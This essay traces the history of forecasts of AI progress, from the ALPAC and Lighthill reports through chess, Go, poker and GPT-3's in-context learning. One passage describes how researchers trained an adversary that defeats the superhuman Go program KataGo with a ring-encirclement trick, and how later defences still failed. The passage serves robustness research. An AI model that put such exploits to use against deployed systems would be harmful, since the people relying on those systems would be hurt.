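In 1964 Pierce became chairman of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which three US government agencies had set up to examine machine translation. Its report, ALPAC (1966), concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that none was "in immediate prospect".

The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. The Russian name for a guinea pig literally means "little sea pig", and a system descended from Georgetown's later work translated it as "the maritime piglets". Another system printed all the alternatives when it could not choose between them. Its first sentence has eleven such places, with two to four options each, which combine into nearly 70,000 possible sentences. Many of the options are near-synonyms, and a person can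 dismiss others at a glance, but the program could not. The Georgetown demonstration had avoided this multiplication of possible translations by using short sentences and few ambiguous words.

The committee also had measurements of how useful machine translations were. In one study, people reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing helped, but the Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33.

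Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that the translation quality was poor but finds several faults in the report. It compared the four systems unfavorably with the 1954 demonstration, although that program had only translated sentences its makers chose. It considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian, ignoring businesses and other languages. Its figure of $20 million for research on machine translation and related subjects included much other work, and US research on machine translation may have cost $12 million to $13 million. One of the four samples came from a forerunner of SYSTRAN, which the European Commission began using about ten years later.

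Readers also took the report to be more pessimistic than it was. The committee thought quick success "very unlikely", but it favored continuing research for the sake of science. Many people concluded that machine translation was hopeless, and large-scale US government funding stopped for about twenty years.

In a letter published with the report, Pierce traced the underlying error to small experiments with miniature models of language, which he wrote had "proved seriously deceptive". He argued that researchers would meet the real problems only with a large enough grammar, dictionary and collection of text. This was an argument for bigger tests, and it implies that a small experiment that fails can mislead too.

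### Dreyfus and the chess program

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the inference on different grounds in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He argued that people don't solve problems by checking possibilities one by one. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising before working out any moves, and a listener uses the situation to settle what an ambiguous sentence means. Programs that lacked these abilities had to search instead, so he expected quick success on simple problems and then stagnation.

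Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of his day. The failure of those methods was good evidence against using them on larger problems, but weak evidence about what computers could do with other methods.

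Dreyfus had also written that no program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 he played Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and lost. His critics were delighted, but he replied that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting what later ones could do. The loss showed that his description had gone out of date within two years, but not that he was wrong about language or everyday judgment, where programs had made no comparable advance.

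### SHRDLU and the Lighthill report

The most impressive small demonstration came a few years later, when Terry Winograd, a student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated table covered with colored blocks and pyramids. A user could type an order to pick up a block, and SHRDLU would first move anything on top of it. If the user mentioned "the pyramid" when there were several, SHRDLU asked which one. It could also answer questions about what it had done earlier. It therefore passed Weizenbaum's test of drawing valid conclusions from what it was told, but only in conversations about the simulated table and the objects on it.

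Some researchers took SHRDLU as a sign that the whole field was about to recover. The mathematician James Lighthill disagreed in a survey for Britain's Science Research Council, published with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He was new to the field and had spent two months on it. Respected scientists had written to him that a general-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s.

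Lighthill blamed the field's disappointments mainly on the combinatorial explosion, the growth that turns 2 million sequences into 3.8 trillion. He observed that programs did well only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject. SHRDLU had needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming just to hold a slow conversation about a table of blocks. It could resolve ambiguities by proving theorems about the table because there was so little on it. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to make this method unworkable for a wider range of subjects.

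The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were looking for heuristics to overcome it. He argued that nobody could yet know how far these heuristics would go, so Lighthill's pessimism was almost "an act of faith". That was a fair objection to a prediction about the distant future, but Lighthill was right about the next few decades. As he had suspected, nobody built a highly general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the century.

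Lighthill was less reliable about the difficulty of tasks than about the failure of particular methods. He wrote that recognizing handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on handwritten checks. He also thought that the combinatorial explosion would limit learning programs for speech to tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Later programs avoided this limit by learning statistical patterns from many examples instead of considering every combination. His report led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

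### Names that promise too much

McCarthy rejected most of Lighthill's argument but admitted that AI had a "look ma, no hands" disease. Researchers would get a computer to do something new and publish the result, often without a coherent explanation of how the program worked, so readers could not tell whether the method would work on anything else.

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott described a related problem. He complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then believed those names were accurate. He suggested renaming UNDERSTAND to G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it did some understanding. He thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that the program's inventors should have called it the "Local-Feature-Guided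 Network Searcher".

Misleading names encourage people to generalize from small demonstrations. A routine called UNDERSTAND that handles sentences about blocks sounds as if it should handle sentences about politics once someone adds the vocabulary. If the routine is called G0034, the name doesn't suggest this, and its author has to explain why it would work on a new subject. But changing the names can't show that a program lacks an ability, since SHRDLU would still have picked up the right block if Winograd had replaced every name in it with a number.

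## Games as measures of progress: chess, Go and poker

In a game, an opponent supplies the problems and the rules determine the winner, so a programmer can't pick easy examples or argue about the result. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) quotes Claude Shannon's 1950 case for chess. Shannon argued that the moves and the goal are sharply defined, the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, and a human opponent gives "a clear measure of the machine's ability".

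A win at a game mostly establishes that the program plays it well. It shows that the program has a general ability people need to play well, such as reasoning, only if no program could win without that ability. Goethe called chess "the touchstone of the intellect", and many people assumed it would test the intellect of machines too.

### Elo ratings

Chess also has a rating scale that covers beginners, world champions and computers. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it. If players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, A's expected score per game is

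E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Equal players expect 0.5 each, and a player who is 200 points ahead expects 0.76. Players who score more than the formula predicts gain points, and those who score less lose them.

In 1968 David Levy, a strong Scottish player, bet that no chess program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts Levy's rating at 2380, and the program's was about 2000. Under the Elo formula, the program's expected score was 1/(1 + 10^0.95), or about 0.10 points per game, which is 0.6 points over six games. It scored 1.5. A short match can easily differ that much from the expected score, so one result is a rough guide to a player's strength.

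### Why the ratings rose in a line

Chess programs search ahead, as the puzzle programs of the 1950s did, and then score the positions they reach. A typical position has about 38 legal moves. A method called alpha-beta pruning skips a move once the program finds a reply that makes it worse than an alternative, which cuts the effective number of choices to about six. A computer six times as fast can therefore look one half-move further ahead.

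In the 1970s, programmers found that each extra half-move a chess program looked ahead added about 200 rating points. At that rate, doubling a computer's speed adds about 77 points. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimates that computing power doubled every two years in that period, which would add about 39 points a year. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reports a historical estimate of roughly 40 points a year since 1960. Faster hardware would then account for the whole gain, but Grace thinks better software clearly contributed, so the close match is partly luck. Still, exponential growth in computing helps explain why chess ratings rose in a straight line. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) found the same relationship in Go, weather prediction and two other fields.

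The ratings below come from Hsu and colleagues, except the 1974 rating, from Creative Computing (1984), and the 1988 rating, from Regan.

| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Mac Hack | 1500 |
| 1974 | Chess 4.0 and Kaissa | 1600 |
| 1979 | A later version of Chess 4.0 | 2000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200 |
| 1988 | Hitech | 2400 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 |

### Testing the line against the experts

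In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a successor to Deep Thought, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Could someone have predicted the date by extending a straight line through the ratings of earlier chess computers?

Hsu and colleagues imply that Kasparov's best rating was about 2900 on the scale they used for their machine. The best-fitting straight line through the five ratings up to 1988 rises by 44 points a year and reaches 2900 in late 1999. Adding Deep Thought's rating moves the date to mid-1998. Lowering the target by 100 points makes these dates about two years earlier, so they are rough. In 1986 Levy had drawn a line through ratings from 1967 to 1985, which gave a date of 1994.

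In 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players at a computer chess championship in Edmonton guessed when a computer would defeat the world champion. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion, reports a mean guess of 2005, leaving out people who said never, and a median of about 2000. Extending the trend line available in 1989 gave a more accurate date than the mean guess and was about as accurate as the median. It was far more accurate than some individual guesses, including that of Levy, who guessed 2014 despite his own extrapolation.

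Knowing more about chess programs did not always help. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, had answered 2000. By 1993 he had spent a couple of years on the single problem of how a program should judge a pawn with no neighbors to protect it and no enemy pawns in its way, and he moved his forecast to between 2010 and 2020. His program did handle such pawns badly, but a program could beat Kasparov without solving that problem well. Kasparov had made a similar mistake in January 1988, when he answered "No way" to a reporter who asked whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. Deep Thought defeated one ten months later.

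Deep Thought's own developers, by contrast, were too optimistic. They planned a machine 1,000 times as fast, which would look almost four half-moves further ahead. They expected each half-move to add 200 rating points, raising the machine's rating from about 2600 to 3400, and thought it might beat Kasparov as soon as 1992. Experiments with Belle had already shown smaller gains from each half-move beyond a depth of seven, so they had reason to expect a lower rating. Another group at the same university concluded in 1990 that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between the two projections.

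Just before the 1997 match, DeCoste (1997) wrote in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* that he still had "considerable doubts" that Deep Blue's brute-force approach would beat Kasparov. He had some reason to doubt it, since Kasparov had won 4–2 the year before and had won the last game decisively.

### How strong was Deep Blue?

Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a rating advantage of 58 points, but the match was level before the final game. If Kasparov had won that game, he would have won the match, and the date people remember for a computer beating the world champion would be later.

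Regan estimated ratings from the quality of the moves instead of the results. He got 2850 ± 190 for Deep Blue and 2585 ± 260 for Kasparov, so Kasparov probably played well below his usual strength. Levy (1997) placed Deep Blue among the world's four best players but did not say it was the best.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses a stricter standard, the year in which a program's rating passed the highest human rating. That was 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 and Kasparov's record stood at 2851. By this standard, the experts' mean of 2005 is off by one year and the straight line is too early, but 1997 is the fairer date because the 1989 question was about a machine becoming world champion, while the 2006 figure comes from a list of programs running on ordinary computers.

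By either standard, the improvement was gradual. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump as large as ten years of ordinary progress between 1984 and 2018.

### Go after Deep Blue

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. A player often has about 250 legal moves, and unfinished positions are much harder to score than in chess because every stone is the same and its value depends on whether its group will survive. The weaker player can start with extra stones, called handicap stones, and the number of them roughly measures the gap between the players.

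The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) appeared two months after Deep Blue's win. In it, David Fotland, who wrote one of the best Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans. According to the Deccan Herald, he reasoned that an intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. That was good evidence that the programs were weak, but not of how quickly they would improve.

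They improved a great deal from 2006, when Rémi Coulom and others developed *Monte Carlo tree search*. Instead of scoring an unfinished position, the program plays many partly random games from it to the end and counts the wins. It then spends more of its time on the moves that have done well. In a common version, it next tries the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n),

where n is how many simulated games started with that move, w is how many of them it won, N is the total for all moves and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and that the program has won 54 of 90 games with move A and 5 of 10 with move B. A's value is 0.60 + 0.23 = 0.83, and B's is 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18. The program tries B next, because ten games are too few to dismiss it.

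Researchers had published a warning of this. By 2001, surveys of computer Go had noted that simple programs using random games could beat much more complicated ones on small boards. In 2007, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new algorithm could take on strong human players. In 2009, the program Fuego beat a world-class professional on a small board without a handicap (IEEE Spectrum, 2014).

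Grace found that Zen, a leading program, gained close to one amateur rank a year on the full board between 2009 and 2013. One rank is worth about one handicap stone. In March 2014 Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap, as The Escapist's *Computer Beats Grandmaster Yoda at Go* reported. Asked when a machine would win without a handicap, Coulom said "I think maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had also guessed about ten years. His date was nearly right, but he expected chess-style search to succeed and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant role.

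### How far AlphaGo departed from the trend

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. One network learned from expert games which moves were worth considering, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Another learned to estimate who was winning. The search could then ignore most of the roughly 250 moves available each turn and judge positions without relying only on simulated games.

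In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* says people had expected such a win to be at least a decade away. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, was much stronger than Fan and predicted he would lose one game at most. In March 2016 he won only the fourth of his five games against AlphaGo. AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*.

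If programs had kept improving by one stone a year, one that needed four stones against Yoda in 2014 would have been level with him in about 2018. Lee was somewhat stronger, so AlphaGo's win came two or three years early by this measure. Comparing AlphaGo with other programs suggests a bigger jump. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four stones, a lead that would have taken more than four years to build at the earlier rate. That may overstate the advance, because AlphaGo had much more computing power than most of its rivals had used, and a program that beats another by a wide margin won't necessarily beat people by as much.

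AlphaGo was therefore probably two to five years ahead of the trend. This is a real departure, but much smaller than the errors in the best-known forecasts. Extending the trend in 2014 would have given a date about two years too late, while Coulom's guess was eight years too late and Hut's was more than eighty. Hut later admitted that he had been "way off".

In December 2014, a group that included David Silver, later one of AlphaGo's leading developers, reported in a paper that a neural network could predict an expert's next Go move 55% of the time. Without any search, the network beat an older program, GNU Go, in 97% of games and matched a strong Monte Carlo program. Combining the network with search was an obvious next step, and Scientific American argues that AlphaGo contained no genuinely novel insights. Readers of the 2014 paper could not have worked out how well the combination would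 play, but they had reason to shorten a ten-year forecast.

### Poker and a milestone that experts missed

Chess and Go players can see the whole position, but poker players can't see each other's cards, so a poker program has to guess what its opponents hold and vary its bets so they don't give away its own hand. In 2019 a program called Pluribus, which had learned mostly by playing against copies of itself, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. In the main experiment, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. After the developers used a statistical method to remove some of the luck, its winnings were about 5 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

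In a survey three years later, machine-learning researchers gave a median answer of 2027 for when AI would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that all three judges who graded the survey's milestones thought Pluribus had reached this one in 2019. Researchers in a 2016 survey had predicted that it would happen that year.

The respondents had two possible excuses, though neither explains very well why their typical answer was five years away. Every hand in the experiment began with the same number of chips, whereas tournament players face growing bets and stacks of very different sizes, so the experiment did not strictly show that Pluribus would win a tournament. But a program that could beat professionals at the hardest part of the task was unlikely to need five more years for the rest. The respondents may also have assumed that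 a survey about the future would not include something that had already happened.

The respondents had published at leading machine-learning conferences, but most did not work on poker. If the judges are right, the developers had demonstrated the ability by 2019, and many researchers in neighboring fields had still not accepted it in 2022. The recognition lag would be at least three years, even though the result had appeared in *Science* and in the press.

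### What a win says about intelligence

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and so would not be "exclusively" a chess player. Deep Blue disproved this. Hsu and colleagues had already written that Deep Thought "sees far but notices little, remembers everything but learns nothing". In a UC Santa Cruz article, the computer scientist Robert Levinson said that IBM had written "a terrific program to play chess, that's all".

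The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Hofstadter's book also popularized the saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, which he attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

Skeptics say that a task requires intelligence, and when a machine does it, they call the method mere computation and name a harder task. Many AI researchers regard this as moving the goalposts. If skeptics do this every time, no achievement could change their minds. After 1997, as Hsu recalled, critics complained that his team had tailored its methods to one narrow problem, and they proposed Go as a better test.

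Other people think the skeptics were learning that chess was a poor test. Among humans, great chess players are usually good at other demanding things, so it was reasonable to guess that a machine would need broad abilities too. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play great chess through enormous search instead. Someone who had believed Hofstadter then had to conclude either that Deep Blue was generally intelligent, which was plainly false, or that chess did not require general intelligence. Dropping chess from the list was the right response to the evidence.

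For chess, this second view is mostly right about the general claim. The critics also gave a good reason for choosing Go. DeCoste wrote that the game's complexity "seems certain to protect it from brute-force approaches", and it did. AlphaGo succeeded by learning which moves to consider, so it passed a test that Deep Blue's methods would have failed.

Critics can more fairly be accused of moving the goalposts when they give no such reason, or deny what the machine has plainly done. AlphaGo could play only Go, but its methods applied widely, which a critic who called it just another Deep Blue would have overlooked. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, starting from only the rules of each. Its chess rating was just below 3500.

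Some skeptics had expected machines to struggle with chess because great players rely on intuition. After 1997, others made the same argument about Go, but they should have given it less weight because it had already failed for chess.

### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

Even the narrower claim that a program plays well can be too broad. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo, a free Go program stronger than any human, by finding its weaknesses. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings well above human strength.

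The adversary's best trick is to let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a ring of its own, then slowly surround that ring from outside. KataGo keeps treating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and then loses a large part of the board. Human players can also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

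Human amateurs could easily beat the adversary, so it was not good at Go in the ordinary sense. Yet a 97% score against KataGo would put it about 600 Elo points above KataGo, which would itself beat almost any amateur. No set of Elo ratings for the adversary, KataGo and the amateurs fits all of these results.

KataGo's rating still predicted well how it would do against people who played normally, so it was fair to call it superhuman in that sense. But the rating did not show that no human could beat it, because its usual opponents had not been searching for positions it misjudged. KataGo's developers later trained it on examples of the ring attack, and Gleave's group tried other defenses, including a different kind of neural network. In 2024 the group reported that newly trained adversaries could still beat every defended version it tested, mostly with variations on the same attack.

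## In-context learning: an ability nobody had trained for directly

AlphaZero used one learning method for three board games, but DeepMind still had to train a separate network for each game. In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could do a new task when given a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text. People disagreed at first about whether the result was a new kind of ability or just a more expensive way of producing fluent prose.

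### A prompt with worked examples

The first line of the word-puzzle prompt below is an example from the GPT-3 paper, and the others are invented in the same format.

```
lyinevitab = inevitably
ngmorni = morning
tlebot = bottle
dengar =
```

In each line, someone has moved letters from the end of a word to the front. The model takes the four lines as the start of a document and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the examples have worked, "garden" gets a high probability. The software chooses a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a line break.

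The model's parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, don't change while the model uses the examples. The examples affect the prediction only because they are part of the text the model is given. If the user starts again with "dengar =" alone, the examples no longer have any effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares this to a loss of long-term memory.

In 2020, researchers usually got a language model to do a task by *fine-tuning* it, which meant collecting thousands of examples of the task and using them to change the model's parameters. The resulting model was specialized for that task, so they had to repeat the process for each new one.

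### Early signs

In-context learning depends on describing a task in text. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) described ten tasks this way, including translation, summarizing and judging whether a film review was positive. To get a translation, a user asked "What is the translation from English to German?" One network did about as well as ten separately trained ones, but it had learned the tasks from labelled examples, including almost 197,000 sentence pairs for translation.

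A year later, OpenAI researchers dropped the labelled examples. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues reasoned that ordinary web pages already contain demonstrations of many tasks. One page in their training data quoted a man who hated the word "perfume" and thought it sounded somewhat better in French, as "parfum". A model that can translate will predict the end of that sentence better, so training on text rewards translation a little even when nobody has set it as a task.

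OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8 million web pages, then tested it on tasks without further training. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" after the article, as internet users do before a short version of a long post. The summaries scored barely higher than three random sentences from the article, but summaries generated without the cue scored much lower. For translation, the researchers put pairs of English and French sentences in the prompt, with an equals sign between the two sentences in each pair.

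GPT-2's translations from French scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The best system trained without example translations scored 33.5. GPT-2's score still surprised the researchers, because they had removed foreign-language pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. On a set of factual questions, GPT-2 got 4.1% right, while the smallest of their four models got no more than 1%.

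Readers of the paper in 2019 could therefore have seen in-context learning in a weak form, with signs that it grew with model size. It was not yet a capability jump, because GPT-2 was too poor at these tasks to be useful. Radford and colleagues wrote that its performance without task training was "still far from use-able".

### What GPT-3 could and could not do

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, thought it plausible that in-context learning would keep improving with size. To find out, they trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, of which the largest is GPT-3. They tested each model in three ways:

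- *zero-shot*, with only an instruction
- *one-shot*, with an instruction and one example
- *few-shot*, with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100

On trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64% zero-shot, 68% one-shot and 71% few-shot. The best earlier system scored 68%, although it was fine-tuned for the task and could look up documents. Examples helped GPT-3 far more when the task was strange. In one test, it had to recover words that had symbols inserted between their letters, such as "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8% of the time with no example, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-3 was learning the task from the prompt, since such puzzles are probably rare on the web.

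The table shows few-shot scores for four of the eight models, by number of parameters.

| Task | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 32% | 52% | 58% | 71% |
| Analogies from a college entrance exam | 41% | 52% | 54% | 65% |
| Removing inserted symbols | 4% | 11% | 27% | 67% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 5% | 12% | 56% | 100% |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

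College applicants had averaged 57% on the analogies. GPT-3's failure on backwards words is less surprising given that it receives text in tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word, rather than letter by letter.

A researcher who tested only small models could have concluded that putting worked examples in the prompt hurts performance. On a test of supplying the last word of a passage, adding examples raised GPT-3's score from 76% to 86% but lowered the smallest model's from 43% to 22%.

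GPT-3 also failed at things that fine-tuned models did well. It scored 49% when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing gives 50%, and the researchers could not find a phrasing that worked much better. It was weak at deciding whether one sentence implied another. It scored 47% on English exams for high-school students, while the best fine-tuned model scored 90%. Brown and colleagues also noticed that it had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

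GPT-3's developers suggested that it might do badly at comparing sentences because it reads only from left to right, and that a model that reads in both directions might do better. But in 2022 Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that also reads from left to right, scored above chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

Some of GPT-3's good scores could have come from memory, because a bug had left parts of the tests in its training data. The researchers searched that data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found 17. GPT-3 got 80% of the problems right, so it can't have memorized many of the answers in that form. Its mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a 1, also looked like those of someone doing the sum. On a test of pronouns, however, 132 of the 273 items were in the training data. Removing the suspect items lowered the score by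 only 2.6%, and the researchers marked the result with an asterisk.

### Why a good forecast of error did not help

OpenAI had predicted one thing about GPT-3 very well. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues there had published *scaling laws*, fitted formulas for a model's *loss*, its average error in predicting text. For each token, the error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If training data and computing time are not the limit, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

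L = (k/N)^0.076,

where k is a constant. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84. Going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion should cut it by about 30%. Brown and colleagues found that a similar law relating loss to training computation still held, with only slight deviations, when they extended it a hundredfold.

But no formula predicted what a model with 30% less loss would be able to do. Suppose one token in 100,000 on the web is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to zero as it learns to add. Its average loss would fall by only 0.00005, which is too little to see on a graph.

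Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. They give three examples of skills that appeared abruptly while the loss fell smoothly:

- **Arithmetic.** GPT-3's smaller relatives, with fewer than 6 billion parameters, got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion model got 8% and GPT-3 got 80%.
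- **Exam questions.** Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on a broad multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%. The 280-billion version scored 60%.
- **Programming.** The share of a Google model's programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% when its size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters. It had barely risen over the previous hundredfold increase.

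The first two jumps may look more abrupt than they were. OpenAI tested no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether addition improved gradually across that range. Researchers have since disputed how much of the suddenness came from all-or-nothing scoring. Still, a forecaster with only the loss curve and a 6-billion-parameter model would have had little reason to expect GPT-3 to add reliably.

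### The reception in 2020

Brown and colleagues posted their paper on May 28, 2020. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, bears the same date, though he later revised it. He argued that GPT-3 was different in kind from GPT-2 because it could learn new tasks from a few examples, and admitted that he had expected the gains from size to run out by about 100 billion parameters. He also complained of "remarkably little interest from researchers" and argued that standard benchmarks mostly missed the change.

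Two years later, Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the consensus had been disappointment at moderate gains for an enormous model. This is an enthusiast's recollection of his opponents' views, but the disappointment is easy to understand. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 and the best fine-tuned model scored 89.0. People who compared GPT-3 with the best specialized model for each task saw that it usually did worse. Branwen was impressed that one model could attempt all the tasks without training for any of them.

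Opinion shifted after OpenAI let some outsiders try GPT-3 that summer. Zimmermann, in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, introduced nine philosophers' responses by quoting a headline that called the model "shockingly good—and completely mindless". By March 2021, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a mainstream survey of the field, was calling it surprising that GPT-3 could do tasks from few or no examples, and noting that GPT-2 mostly could not. At least some of the field, then, recognized the ability in under a year.

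The best-known criticism came in August 2020 from Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, had asked OpenAI for access and not received it, so a colleague ran their tests. They wrote the beginnings of short stories and let GPT-3 continue them. These are four of the six they published:

| Situation | GPT-3's continuation |
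|---|---|
| A thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it | The person dies |
| A dining table is too wide for the doorway | The host cuts the door in half and removes the top |
| A lawyer's suit is stained, but his bathing suit is clean | He wears the bathing suit to court |
| Someone left clothes at the dry cleaner's and asks where they are | "I have a lot of clothes." |

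Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learned "correlations between words, and nothing more". They were right that nobody should trust it for advice, and its lapses into nonsense matched weaknesses that Brown and colleagues had reported. But their tests gave less support to the broader conclusion. None of the six prompts contained a worked example, although the paper they were criticizing was largely about what the model could do with examples. Most of the prompts were also stories to continue rather than questions to answer, and if a story stresses that a character can't smell his drink, his death may well be a plausible continuation.

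They anticipated part of this objection. When they asked GPT-3 whether the juice mixture was safe or dangerous, it correctly answered "safe." They replied that a user can't know beforehand which wording will work. That is a strong argument about reliability but a weaker one about capability, because a tester can try several wordings. The correct answer didn't prove much, since a random guess would be right half the time.

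They overreached most clearly with a story from a 1972 thesis, in which one child warns another not to buy Jack a toy top because he already has one. When GPT-3 failed to follow the story, they wrote that the example "remains outside the scope of AI natural-language technology", although they had tried only one system with one prompt.

Stephen Downes, a writer on education, replied that the mistakes were linguistic and that ten times more data would fix them. Marcus and Davis expected more data to bring fluency, but not trustworthy intelligence. Later models improved on such questions, and a current chatbot will answer that the clothes are still at the dry cleaner's. But this doesn't show that Downes was right about data, because developers also began training models on human feedback.

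Published test items also become poor tests. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, describes asking GPT-3 to explain a meaningless correlation. GPT-3 had once talked about corn, krill and North Korean cell phones, but now it sensibly answered every time that there was no known reason. The post raised the suspicion that OpenAI was patching known failures. A fairer retest would use new stories with the same kinds of traps.

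*larger language models may disappoint you* went further than Marcus and Davis by predicting that larger models would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but that "little will come of it". The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude is hard to reconcile with that prediction.

### Scrambling the labels

The enthusiasts could also be wrong, because the examples in a prompt may only trigger an ability the model already has, rather than teach it a new task as the name "in-context learning" implies. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues tested this by giving models examples with randomly chosen labels. A prompt for judging film reviews might label "a wonderful film" as negative and "a waste of two hours" as positive.

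If the examples in a prompt had random labels, a model that relied entirely on them would find no pattern and do no better than chance. Across a dozen models, including GPT-3, random labels usually lowered accuracy by only 0 to 5 percentage points, while giving no examples lowered it much more. The examples seemed to help mostly by showing the format, the possible labels and the sort of text to expect.

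This was a good check on overclaiming, but it covered only classification and multiple-choice tasks, which may well have appeared in the models' training data. Its results were also averages, and other researchers soon reported that correct labels mattered a good deal on some tasks and with some prompts.

In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google tried a sharper test with larger models. They reversed every label in the examples, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. Answers were still scored against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed ones would score below the 50% expected from guessing. Small models mostly kept to what they had learned in training, while the largest, including PaLM, often followed the reversed labels and scored well below 50%. Large models were also better at using meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", which they could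 connect to the reviews only through the examples. Min's result therefore did not hold for all language models.

### How a network can learn without changing

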